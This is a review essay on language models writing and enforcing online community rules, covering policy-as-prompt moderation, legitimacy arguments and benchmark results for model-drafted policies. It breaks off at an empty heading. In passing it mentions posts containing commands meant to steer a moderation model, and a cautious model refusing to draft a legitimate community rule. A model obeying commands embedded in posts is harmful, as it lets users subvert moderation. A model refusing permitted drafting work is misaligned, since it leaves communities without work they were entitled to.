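# Using language models to write and enforce rules on online platforms

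## How platforms make rules and what a language model can do in the process

Online platforms and forums govern themselves largely through written rules. A platform such as Facebook or Reddit publishes a content policy, which states what users may and may not post, with definitions and exceptions. The people who run a single group or forum, usually volunteers, often add community rules. Platforms and communities also have norms, which are the behaviour members expect of each other whether or not it is written down. Moderation means deciding what happens to posts and accounts under the rules, such as whether to remove a post, warn its author or ban an account. Platforms, volunteers and researchers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write, rewrite and enforce rules. Far more is known about applying rules than about writing them.

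### Companies and volunteers

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), writing from Spotify, describe the usual hierarchy of policy documents. Platform-wide principles come first, followed by policies for particular products, and then detailed guidelines for the people who review posts or label them as training data. Annotators test a draft by inventing scenarios and looking for edge cases, and they report where the wording fails. On this view, a good policy is one that reviewers can apply without having helped to write it. Reviewers often work for outside contractors, judge a post in seconds and have to memorise policies that change frequently.

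Teaching them is slow. At Meta, according to Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, policy staff first label a few hundred representative examples, which settle what the policy means in practice. Training expert reviewers then takes a couple of months. Getting from a few hundred reliable labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and multiplies the labelling cost at least tenfold. Much of the everyday sorting has already passed to software: Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, note that automatic classifiers are the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases, appeals and data labelling. (An appeal is a user's request that someone look at a moderation decision again.)

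Volunteer moderators write rules for people they partly know. Reddit has more than 100,000 active communities, called subreddits. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025), Reddit's employees enforce the sitewide content policy, while each community's moderators make and enforce its own rules. Seering (2019) interviewed moderators on Twitch, Reddit and Facebook and found that most felt no connection to the company's staff. Many on Twitch and Facebook did not know what the platform's content policy was. Fewer than a third had had a formal conversation about what the role required. The moderators tended to start with a warning and saw themselves partly as teachers. They welcomed tools that caught malware links or pornography but wanted to make the hard decisions themselves.

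### Norms at three levels

Subreddits enforce some norms that are common to nearly all of Reddit and others that would puzzle an outsider. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, measured this using 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 large subreddits over ten months in 2016 and 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, to predict what its moderators would remove. They then ran every classifier on every comment, grouped the subreddits whose classifiers agreed, and read samples of the comments to name the norm behind each removal.

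Macro norms apply sitewide. One is the norm against racist hate speech, which at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted would be removed. Meso norms hold across a group of subreddits, some of which remove comments that only say thank you. Micro norms are specific to one community. On r/AskScience, for example, moderators remove comments that explain a new discovery with high-school science.

The method has limits. The researchers could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined, and automatic filters made some of the removals. Macro norms also differ from the company's content policy. Criticising moderators counted as a violation nearly everywhere, but this reflects how moderators behave and is a poor principle to copy. Chandrasekharan and colleagues themselves call it problematic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) points out that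 some subreddits expressly permit what the macro norms forbid, such as vulgar or sexualised comments.

Most of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found had no counterpart in a subreddit's written rules. A model trained on web text will probably include a ban on slurs when it drafts rules, even if nobody asks for one, because many published rule sets contain one. But a norm peculiar to one forum may exist only in its moderators' habits, and then somebody has to describe it to the model.

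### How people write rules without AI

Many online communities have no written rules. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found rules in 523 of 1,000 subreddits drawn from the more popular ones, with an average of about seven rules each. In a wider set of 100,000 subreddits, closer to a quarter had rules.

People who write rules for online communities usually borrow from existing ones. Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan-made encyclopaedias on the platform Fandom, and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites that exchange posts. Most had looked for templates in other communities, copied what seemed to fit and adjusted it. Some Fediverse administrators copied a whole rule set, often that of the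 large server mastodon.social, and never changed it. They used familiar rules partly to save effort and partly to signal to administrators of other servers that somebody was in charge. Those administrators can cut off a server that looks badly run.

Fiesler and colleagues found that only 3% of 3,789 Reddit rules appeared verbatim on more than one subreddit. The two findings are consistent if Reddit's moderators borrow ideas for rules but reword them. They have a reason to do so, since rules also keep neighbouring communities distinct. Kiene and colleagues interviewed a moderator who helps run both r/explainlikeimfive and r/nostupidquestions, and who keeps the rules strict in one and loose in the other so that they remain different places.

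After a community is founded, its rules change mostly in response to problems. Seering found that virtually all rule changes were responses to unexpected incidents. "If the rule is there, it's because somebody broke it," one Facebook moderator said. The interviews by Kiene and colleagues include many such cases. In a subreddit for trading living plants by mail, members pushed out the old moderators for failing to stop scams, and the new ones immediately required verification photos and a payment method with buyer protection. A server for Boston musicians limited promotion to two posts per event after concert notices began to crowd out conversation.

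Community leaders improvise their rules, though not always carelessly. One wiki leader tests each proposed rule against imagined edge cases. A subreddit moderator described rewriting the rules to match how the team had been applying them. The usual constraint is time. The moderators of a Korean drama forum, for example, improved their rules only when the pandemic kept them at home.

Members seldom have a say in the rules. The moderators Seering interviewed occasionally asked members for feedback, but members could not vote on the outcome. Kiene and colleagues found a few exceptions on Reddit. The plant traders hold polls, and when a poll ends in an even split, the moderators ask again a month later.

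Across thousands of Reddit communities, members' views of how moderators governed improved after a new rule appeared, but the improvement faded after about six months. This is only a correlation, and communities differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell whether new rules help. Moderators also tend to add rules after an incident, so part of the improvement may be recovery from that incident. But if new rules produce only a few months of goodwill, a tool that writes them faster will not produce much more.

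### Three jobs and four degrees of delegation

A language model can draft a new rule, revise an existing one or apply a rule to a post. For each task, people can separately choose how much authority to give the model. It may only make suggestions, draft something complete for a person to approve, make decisions that people review afterwards, or decide alone. The table shows each task at each level of authority, using a gardening forum as the example.

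| | Drafting a rule | Revising a rule | Applying a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggests** | Lists subjects the rules might cover | Points out that "advertising" has no definition | Marks a post as worth a look |
| **Drafts for approval** | Writes a rule that moderators edit and publish | Words an exception that moderators accept or reject | Prepares a removal that a moderator confirms |
| **Decides subject to review** | Publishes a rule that moderators can withdraw | Changes the wording and notifies the moderators | Removes the post; the author can appeal to a person |
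| **Decides alone** | Publishes a rule that nobody checks | Rewrites the rules as posts change | Removes the post, with no person to appeal to |

*Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) describes an example of the second row of the table. For a neighbourhood WhatsApp group, Meta's chatbot proposed a blanket ban on business promotion, and the group's administrator changed it to let people from the community promote their own businesses.

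Platforms used the arrangement in the third row to apply rules before they had language models. Automod, Reddit's older tool, acts on posts that match keywords or patterns set by moderators, who then review what it caught by mistake. When Palla and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, language models also mostly worked under human oversight. Neumann and colleagues argue that a model should only assist people or supplement their deliberation because it cannot take responsibility for a decision, an objection that better accuracy would not resolve.

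The rows are less distinct in practice. A moderator who confirms several hundred removals prepared by a model every hour has delegated more than "approval" suggests. The columns also overlap, because people learn what is wrong with a rule by applying it. One Twitch moderator told Seering that he avoided automated moderation because arguing over what to allow helped both him and his community grow.

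### Policy-as-prompt

Most current work on applying rules uses policy-as-prompt, which means giving a language model the written policy and a post and asking whether the post breaks the policy. The model that answers is called the reader model, to distinguish it from the person or model that wrote the policy.

The model receives three pieces of text. The first is an instruction that sets the task, for example to review a post and answer yes or no. The second is the policy, with its definitions and exceptions. The third is the post, along with any context the platform supplies. Liu and colleagues' example prompt includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model returns a label, violation or no violation, and often the reasoning that led to it. Meta's version also returns a probability, and the system counts a post as a violation when that probability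 reaches a set threshold. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more missed violations.

A keyword filter compares the characters in a post with a list or pattern. This works well for some rules, such as r/AskReddit's requirement that every title end in a question mark, which one short pattern can check. In a randomised experiment with 97,616 users in 33 subreddits, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues showed people pattern-based guidance while they were typing, and Automod removed 34.9% fewer of their posts. But a pattern can't express a rule such as "be kind". Even if a forum simply banned selling, a filter for the words "for sale" would block a gardener's question about where roses are for sale but allow "I have dahlias looking for a home, message me for prices".

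A trained classifier can learn such cases from examples, but its training data reflects the policy at the time of labelling. People label posts under the guidelines, and engineers train the classifier to reproduce the labels. When the policy changes, some of the old labels become wrong, and Palla and colleagues observe that relabelling all the posts is often impractical. Giving the classifier the rules as input does not necessarily solve this. Xin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation*, trained such a classifier on 5,958 posts from fashion and gaming subreddits, with moderators' past removals as the labels. The researchers first reduced the communities' rules to six topics for fashion and eight for gaming, which would probably remove any narrow exception.

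The main attraction of policy-as-prompt is that moderators can change a rule by editing a sentence, and the model applies the new wording to the next post. But a mistake in the prompt can affect every decision, while one annotator's misreading in a large labelled dataset tends to be outweighed by thousands of other labels. Palla and colleagues warn that even switching from paragraphs to bullet points can alter the model's answers. Other text can also influence the model. Neumann and colleagues point out that its developer has usually placed higher-priority instructions above the moderator's, and that users can write posts containing commands meant to steer it. They add that edits ought to be tested, which limits how quickly a rule can change.

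Large platforms combine the two approaches. Meta puts the policy in the prompt and also trains the model for the task. Liu and colleagues report that a few hundred examples used with reinforcement learning (training by reward) often worked as well as tens of thousands used with ordinary training. Retraining is still necessary, but it can require far fewer examples.

### Scoring a model on a gardening forum

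Suppose the gardening forum has the rule "no advertising". Its moderators check 100 posts by hand and find that 10 break the rule. They then give the same posts to a reader model, which flags 12. Eight of the 12 are advertisements, and the other four are false alarms, perhaps posts from members praising a brand of compost. The model misses two advertisements.

Suppose 10 of 100 posts break a rule, and a model flags 12 posts, 8 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, which is 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags, which is 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 here and stays low if either precision or recall is low. Researchers prefer F1 to the share of correct answers because violations are rare. The model in this example is right on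 94 of the 100 posts, but a model that flagged nothing would be right on 90.

Members complain that they cannot sell their spare seedlings, so the moderators add an exception for plants that members have grown themselves. Three of the ten violations were sales of this kind, and the model had flagged all three. The new rule allows those posts, so only seven violations remain.

| | Posts that break the rule | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
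|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Exception added, prompt unchanged | 7 | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Exception added to the prompt and applied correctly | 7 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

If nobody updates the prompt, F1 drops to 0.53 because the correct answers have changed, even though the model and the posts have not. Once the moderators add the exception to the prompt and the model applies it correctly, F1 rises to 0.63. The model makes the same six mistakes as at the start, but F1 stays below the original 0.73 because there are now fewer violations, so each mistake lowers the score more. F1 scores under different policies are therefore not directly comparable.

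The exception also requires people to make decisions that they can't get from a score. Someone has to decide whether a nursery owner who joined yesterday counts as a member, and a post will rarely show who grew the plant. Communities have settled the advertising question in their own ways. Kiene and colleagues describe how the moderators of r/cybersecurity put several options to their members and ended up keeping companies' educational posts under the label "Corporate Blog". A reader model tested against that rule would score well for allowing posts with that label, but the same decisions would count as errors on a forum that had voted to remove such posts.

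## The arguments for and against letting a model write the rules

The gardening forum's moderators had to decide for themselves whether members could sell spare seedlings. A language model could have suggested that exception and worded it in seconds. Whether moderators should let a model do this depends partly on facts and partly on what gives people reason to accept a rule. Most published arguments concern models that apply rules, so several need adjusting before they fit models that write rules.

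### Arguments for delegation

The simplest argument for letting a model draft rules is that volunteers don't have the hours to write good ones, while a model can produce a usable draft in minutes. On this view, a group that uses a model will get better rules than one that waits until someone has time. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which volunteer moderators quit mainly because they had too little time or struggled with their fellow moderators. A draft doesn't help with those struggles, though, and typing may be the smallest part of the work, since somebody still has to compare the draft with what members actually do. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), an essay about government agencies, advises against using a model wherever checking its output would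 take as much effort as doing the work. A moderator can easily check three lines about seedlings, but not a two-page code of conduct. The argument assumes that groups still save time overall after checking the draft and making any later repairs, and that assumption needs testing.

People also overlook cases, and forums often write a rule only after something has gone wrong. A model's training text describes most of the ways forums go wrong, so the model could list them in advance, and a group could write rules before it needed them. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that a model could also simulate comment threads, so that the moderators of a new forum with few members could test different ways of intervening.

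A model will mostly foresee trouble that people have already written about. Ascher expects models to do well on widely documented concepts and worse on specific facts that nobody has given them. For example, a model would probably warn plant traders about scams but might not guess that r/AskScience objects to high-school explanations. Anticipating more cases also makes the rules longer. Tech Policy Press reports that Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, listed as an open research question the complexity of the rulesets that moderation with language models can produce. A researcher could test how much a model foresees by giving it a forum's description of itself at its founding and comparing the draft rules with the disputes that followed. The forum would have to be recent or private, because the disputes might otherwise be in the model's training data.

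Another argument for letting a model write the rules is that it could make moderation more consistent. When a rule is vague, the decision depends on which moderator is on duty. A model readily supplies definitions, examples and exceptions, which should help moderators treat similar posts alike. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, describes a case before Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of experts that reviews some of the company's hardest decisions. Facebook had removed a post containing a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, citing a rule against supporting or praising dangerous individuals. The Board found the rule too vague because it gave no examples of support or praise and did not list the individuals. A model asked to review the rule could well have pointed out both gaps.

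However, moderators can apply a precise rule evenly and still get bad results. In another of Huang's cases, Facebook removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot". The removal followed the company's written standards, so more definitions would not have helped. The Board overturned it because it conflicted with Facebook's values and with human rights law. A platform can easily test whether detail makes decisions more even by giving moderators the same posts with a short and a long version of the rule and counting how often they disagree. This test would not measure whether members like the results.

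The most ambitious argument is that a model can read everything thousands of members say about a rule, which a few moderators cannot. If rules that reflect more members' views are better or easier to accept, a model should help write them. Goldberg and colleagues propose that members and moderators define guidelines together, perhaps starting from a model's analysis of existing posts. They also describe systems such as Polis, in which participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and can reveal unexpected agreement between the groups. Understanding one such dialogue in depth typically takes dozens of hours of labour, and a model might save some of that time. These proposals grew out of a meeting of researchers and technologists in April 2024, and Goldberg and colleagues did not test them on rule-writing.

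Someone still has to choose the rule after a model summarises members' opinions. In 2020, several large Facebook groups for mothers split over whether to discuss politics, and even an excellent summary of their members' views would not have settled the question. Relying on summaries also assumes that they are faithful, including to the views of small minorities. Ascher suggests a check for agencies that forums could also use, which is to have the model summarise comments from an old consultation and compare the result with the analysis that people made at the time.

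### Arguments against delegation

Neumann and colleagues raise four objections, which they support with earlier research rather than measurements of their own. They are writing about models that apply a community's rules, so only part of their argument carries over to models that draft rules.

Their objection that a model cannot take responsibility is the easiest to extend from decisions to rules. Members should be able to contest both, and that requires somebody who can answer for them. But a moderator who publishes a model's draft becomes answerable for it, just as Fediverse administrators answer for rules they copy from other servers. If so, the objection applies only to rules that a model publishes without anyone's approval. It is still unclear whether people who approve model-written rules know them well enough to explain them and will change them when a member makes a good case. A researcher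 could ask them a month after publication.

Neumann and colleagues object that moderators use their knowledge of the community to apply rules, and lose this expertise when they stop applying them. Since new rules tend to come out of old cases, the rules then get worse too. A group that let a model draft its rules but still judged posts itself would avoid most of this loss. It might still lose something, because people work out what they want while writing it down. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

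Defenders of delegation can answer that deleting spam teaches moderators very little, and that a model could remove it and leave them the instructive cases. Huang proposes a similar arrangement, in which the model passes the posts it is uncertain about to moderators. This depends on the model being uncertain about the posts it is likely to misjudge, and Huang cites research showing that models tend to be overconfident. Moderators would not see a confident mistake unless the post's author appealed. Researchers could follow moderators for a year or two after they adopt such a tool to see whether they become slower to notice that a norm has changed.

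Neumann and colleagues also expect communities to reword rules that a model misreads, until the rules are limited to what the model can apply and change whenever the model does. Suppose the gardening forum wants members to be patient with beginners, but its reader model flags honest corrections and misses sarcasm. The moderators might give up and write "no insults", which is a different rule. They could instead keep a short text for members and a longer one for the model, but then the model would judge members by a text they may never see, since some moderators would prefer to keep it private to make evasion harder.

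A better reply may be that this pressure existed before language models and is weaker with them, since a keyword filter forces much cruder rules on a forum. Archived community rules could help settle the matter by showing whether groups that adopt a model move towards wording a machine can check, and whether they move further than similar groups without one.

The fourth objection is that a forum's instructions rank below those of the model's developer, so the forum has less control over its own rules than it appears to. When drafting, the model could soften an unusual rule or decline to write it. Goldberg and colleagues mention the subreddit r/BlackPeopleTwitter, which verifies members' race as part of its moderation. A cautious model might well refuse to draft that rule.

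Most community rules, though, are far from anything a model's developer would forbid, and communities already have to work within a platform's content policy. Moderators can also change models. For example, they can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard themselves, and it reasons from whatever policy they supply. Researchers could test how much the higher-ranking instructions matter in practice by making the same drafting requests with and without them.

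Another objection is that communities that used to differ could end up with much the same rules. Thousands of groups would be asking the same few models, which may give similar answers that busy moderators barely change. That would be a loss wherever different rules keep two neighbouring communities distinct. However, groups copied each other's rules long before AI, and a moderator can always ask for something unusual.

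A good way to test whether a model writes the same rules for every forum would be to take a set of borderline posts and see how often its drafts for different forums lead to different decisions, compared with rules that people wrote for those forums. Counting rules that match word for word, as Fiesler and colleagues did on Reddit, would miss a lot, because a model's drafts can forbid the same things in different words.

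### Why accuracy may not be enough

Suppose that models turned out to write clear rules and that reader models applied them almost perfectly. Huang argues that this still would not make moderation legitimate, in the sense that the people under the rules have good reason to accept them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision can be accurate only if there is a right answer, and in practice the right answer is whatever human reviewers decided.
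2. In hard cases, reasonable people disagree, so there may be no agreed answer for a decision to match.
3. Platforms restrict what people can say without a constitution or a vote behind them, so they owe those people a justification.
4. Accuracy therefore cannot justify decisions in hard cases. Platforms have to give good reasons and let users take part.

Some cases are hard because the facts are unclear. An American may read "William is such a Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may recall a slur from the Second World War. Others are hard because two rules conflict. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam under its ban on child nudity, and later restored it because of its historical importance. More labelled examples would not show which consideration should take priority.

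To show how often experts disagree, Huang notes that the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in about twenty years, 26 of them with dissents. This is weak evidence of how common hard cases are, because the court mostly chooses difficult ones. Huang accepts that the great majority of cases on platforms are easy, and keeps accuracy as a standard for those, along with speed and transparency. Even in these cases, a system could be right 99.99% of the time and still be unfair if its few errors fell mostly on one minority. Somebody also has to choose between more false alarms and more missed violations, because precision and recall only measure the result of that choice.

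A defender of accuracy can reply that a chance to participate is little comfort to someone whose innocent post was removed, and that most moderation consists of such ordinary cases. This reply seems right about applying rules but is much less convincing about writing them, because deciding what to allow is often a hard case in Huang's sense, as it was with the seedlings.

Huang's argument also depends on the factual claim that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they get reasons and a say. Huang cites a finding that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later. But people can comply with a rule they consider illegitimate, so more relevant evidence comes from surveys of what users accept and from experience with laws that require explanations and appeals.

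### A rule that its moderator barely read

Political scientists often distinguish three sources of legitimacy. People may have reason to accept a rule because they took part in making it (input legitimacy), because the procedure was fair (throughput legitimacy), or because the rule works well (output legitimacy). Huang uses only two categories, substantive and procedural, and puts participation under procedure. The three-way division is more useful for rules drafted by a model, because such a rule can easily have one kind of legitimacy without another.

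Suppose a moderator of the gardening forum asks a model for a rule on sales, gets nine tidy clauses, skims them and publishes them. Clause seven bans links to commercial sites, but members have always used such links to tell each other where they bought their seeds.

The rule may still work well, since the other eight clauses might be better than anything the moderator would have written, and members may not mind losing the links. But the moderator did not know that when publishing it. Members took no part in making the rule, which is normal on forums where moderators write the rules alone. Those moderators are usually members too, however, and use what they know as members when they word a rule. This rule was worded without that knowledge.

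The procedure seems legitimate because an authorised person approved the rule and announced it before enforcing it. But if someone whose post was removed under clause seven asks why the clause exists, the moderator doesn't know. The model could write a persuasive explanation, but that would not be why the forum adopted the clause, because the forum never had a reason. Huang makes the related point that an explanation of an individual decision must reach a certain quality before it counts as a justification.

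An administrator who copied clause seven from another server would be in the same position, so the fault isn't unique to AI. But a model makes it easier to commit because it produces long, fluent text with almost no effort. Ascher warns that people may defer to a model without enough thought because its text is polished and sounds authoritative, a tendency known as automation bias, and that approval can turn into rubber-stamping. Ascher's main remedy is to generate no more text than people have time to review. Reviewers should also see the prompt behind a draft, ask the model for objections, and repeat the request to see what changes. The gardening moderator could have asked for three clauses instead of nine, or posted the draft for a week before adopting it. Even after publication, the moderator can hear the complaint and either find a good reason for clause seven or delete it, which would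 give members more reason to accept the rules than they had at first.

Government agencies are tempted to do the same, with more at stake. In January 2026, ProPublica reported, from agency records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. One staff member said the department had already used AI on a then-unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed regulation, but one attendee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. US agencies generally have to publish their proposals, respond to significant comments and defend their reasoning in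 court if somebody sues. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the use of AI in rulemaking, Skerry argues that the department's plans would probably fail a court challenge. Forum members rarely have any comparable way to challenge a rule, though their moderators can withdraw a bad one the same day.

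## Benchmark tests of policies drafted and revised by models

An early proposal for using a language model on policy text left the drafting to people. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a loop for finding unclear wording:

1. Policy experts write a policy, choose a small number of posts and label each one under the policy.
2. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, labels the same posts from the policy alone, without seeing the experts' answers.
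3. The experts look at the posts where the labels differ, ask GPT-4 for its reasons and clarify the policy where the wording turns out to be ambiguous.

The experts repeat the last two steps until they are satisfied. They can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model that handles posts in bulk.

Suppose the gardening forum allows members to give away cuttings for the price of postage, and GPT-4 flags such a post as a sale. Its explanation cites the word "payment" in the rule, so the moderators add a sentence about postage. But if GPT-4 had misread a clear rule, or the moderators had mislabelled the post, they should leave the wording alone. If they reworded the rule after every disagreement with GPT-4, they would end up fitting it to the model, which is roughly what Neumann and colleagues fear.

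According to the post, this loop cuts policy development from months to hours. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, repeated the claim in an interview with Semafor. OpenAI gives no data for it, such as timings for particular policies or a comparison with a team working without the model. The post includes a chart, but it shows the quality of GPT-4's labels. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, GPT-4 was about as good as lightly trained moderators and worse than well-trained ones in every area OpenAI tested.

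The claim is plausible for part of the work, since a model can produce in an afternoon the thousands of labels that take months at Meta. But the loop still needs experts to provide the first labels, which determine how a policy is interpreted.

### Deep Policy Research

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, handed the drafting to a model as well. Their system, Deep Policy Research, starts from a one-sentence definition written by a person. For harassment, the definition covers content that may be used to torment or annoy people in real life, or that makes harassment more likely. The system then works in rounds:

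1. The model reads an outline of the policy so far and writes Google queries about whatever is missing.
2. It reads the search results and extracts candidate rules, each with the sentence that supports it.
3. It criticises its own candidates. It scores their relevance from 0 to 10, drops those that are irrelevant or too general, and merges duplicates. Where two rules conflict, it prefers the one with more or better sources.
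4. It writes a key phrase for each rule. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the phrases into 20 groups, and the model gives each group a title and a short summary, merging groups that overlap.

The titled groups become the sections of the policy and the outline for the next round. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. When they tried five rounds on harassment, the first round produced over 74% of the final rules, and rounds after the second added few new groups.

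One of the rules came from a financial regulator's page about misleading investment advertisements. The page warns that words such as "secured", "stable" and "guaranteed" can make a risky investment look safe. The model turned this into a rule that advertisements for financial products should not use such words unless the investment is low-risk. This is a sensible summary of the page, but the reader model that applies the rule sees only the advertisement, which seldom reveals how risky the investment is.

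Other rules strayed further from their sources. A student newspaper, *The Daily Texan*, had reported research in which sex offenders used "I" and "my" less often, and "you" more often, than the decoys they were talking to. From this, the model derived a rule that messages with sexual content often use fewer first-person and more second-person pronouns. The rule doesn't follow, because the research compared offenders with decoys, not sexual messages with ordinary ones, but it evidently passed the self-criticism step. It would also fit harmless messages, such as one telling someone that you found their umbrella.

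### How the drafts scored

Wu and colleagues tested the drafts by giving them to reader models. They kept the reader and the posts the same and changed only the policy in the prompt, so any difference in F1, the score that combines precision and recall, came from the policy. They took the posts from a public OpenAI benchmark covering sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, average F1 rose from 0.752 with the one-sentence definitions to 0.792 with the drafted policies. With Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, it rose from 0.810 to 0.831. Both readers scored lower with six labelled examples in place of a policy than with the definitions (0.707 for Llama and 0.741 for Qwen). Policies that OpenAI's general-purpose research agent wrote from the same definitions scored 0.776 with Llama and 0.800 with Qwen.

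Wu and colleagues write that their system improved on the definitions in every subject with both Llama and Qwen, but their table shows two small losses. Llama's score on sexual content fell from 0.916 to 0.910, and Qwen's score on hate fell from 0.817 to 0.811. The gains were uneven. More than three quarters of Qwen's improvement came from harassment, where F1 rose from 0.670 to 0.752, while its score on violence hardly changed. Llama improved by about 0.04 to 0.06 on everything except sexual content. How much a draft helps therefore depends a good deal on which model reads it, and both of these models were small.

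A second comparison, unlike the first, included a policy written by experts. It used advertisements from Taboola, the advertising company where several of the researchers work. Taboola's policy has a section for each subject, and the researchers replaced one section at a time, leaving the others unchanged. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can also read images, then judged each advertisement from its text and thumbnail. The table gives F1 scores when the model answered once.

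| Section in the prompt | Misrepresentative | Finance claims | Exploitative | Offensive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.714 | 0.68 |
| One-sentence definition | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.839 | 0.679 | 0.69 |
| Deep Policy Research | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.786 | 0.75 |
| Experts' section | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.893 | 0.85 |

The experts' sections raised the average by about 0.17 over having no section, and the model's raised it by about 0.07, or 45% as much. When GPT-4o answered ten times and the researchers took the majority, the model's share of the experts' gain fell to 38%. This share also varied widely by topic, from less than a third on finance claims to about nine tenths on exploitative advertisements. Wu and colleagues attribute the finance gap to the company's own compliance language and detailed disclaimer requirements, which a web search is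 unlikely to find.

Percentages of the experts' score can mislead here. The paper reports that the draft reached 98% of the experts' performance on misrepresentative advertisements, which matches the single-answer figures. But GPT-4o reached 96% with no section on the subject, because it could already recognise most of these advertisements or rely on the rest of the policy.

### What reviewers thought of the rules

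Three senior content reviewers also rated every rule from 0 to 2 for clarity and relevance, and rated the advertising rules for usefulness to the company. They found most of the rules clear and relevant, but not all. For example, 44 of the 125 clarity ratings for self-harm rules were 0, meaning that the rule was too vague to use.

The usefulness ratings came out almost backwards. Finance got the highest average, though the draft fell furthest short of the experts' section there, and misrepresentative advertisements got the lowest, though the two sections scored almost the same. The reviewers also hardly agreed with one another about finance. Their agreement on usefulness was slightly below what chance would produce, while on the other three subjects it was fairly high. (The finance average has an error in it, too. The paper prints a standard deviation of 1.13, which is impossible on a scale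 from 0 to 2. A single rating typed as 22 would account for it, and finance still comes first once that rating is removed.)

The most likely reason for the mismatch is that reviewers rated one rule at a time. A reviewer can see that a rule against promising guaranteed returns is useful, but can't tell from it that the policy lacks a rule about disclaimers. The finance section contained about 160 rules and apparently still missed many of the ones that decided cases. A moderator who skims a long draft and finds each line reasonable could overlook missing rules in much the same way.

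### Prohibitions and descriptions

Wu and colleagues print some of the experts' rules next to the model's, noting that the printed rules are illustrations and not Taboola's official policy. The experts mostly wrote prohibitions and then limited them. Their section on exploitative advertisements bans images of catastrophic scenes but permits coffins, urns and funerals. For car accidents, reviewers must consider both the damage to the vehicle and the state of the people. A badly damaged car is acceptable if everyone in the picture looks calm and has only minor injuries. A cartoon is also acceptable.

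The model's closest rule is that exploitative advertisements "may use images of fatal car crashes to promote their message". It came from a *Daily Mail* article about a campaign that used a picture of the crash that killed Princess Diana. The rule correctly identifies a subject to watch for, but a reviewer couldn't use it to decide what to do with a picture of a dented car. Similarly, the experts ban images of well-known people who died in the last six months, while the model's rule is that exploitative advertisements may profit from a dead celebrity's image. Anyone can apply the six-month limit, although it is arbitrary.

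Some of this probably comes from the instructions. The paper describes rules that pair a condition with a decision, but the printed prompt instructs the model to collect relevant "knowledge" and never mentions allowing or removing anything. Another prompt instructs it to reject items in the wrong format, such as one that prescribes an action when the research concerns a definition. A better prompt could well produce more prohibitions, but the absence of rules based on a company's own experience would be harder to fix. The experts' section on offensive advertisements bans pictures of the inside of a mouth, realistic false teeth without context, and sensationalised stories about the Amish, presumably because staff had repeatedly seen such advertisements.

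### What a match with existing labels can show

In both of these tests, the right answers existed before the model wrote anything. A draft scores well if a reader model that follows it reproduces those answers. This is a sensible test for a company that wants its existing standards in writing, but it can't show whether those standards are wise or whether the people subject to them would accept them.

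If the gardening forum had labelled its posts while it still banned all sales, a draft that allowed sales of spare seedlings would lose points for each one it let through, and a draft that repeated the ban would get full marks, even if members wanted the exception. On the advertisements, the experts had an advantage because the company's policy determined the correct answers. Part of the finance gap may therefore show only that Taboola's standards differ from those on public websites, not that they are better.

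The score also doesn't reflect any rule that no test post triggers. The drafted policy on violence warns about idioms that seem harmless but contribute to desensitisation, which the model took from a page discussing "kill two birds with one stone". On a forum for birdwatchers or hunters, a literal-minded reader could remove a lot of innocent posts under that rule. If the benchmark contains few such idioms, the rule barely lowers the draft's score.

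### Rules from past decisions

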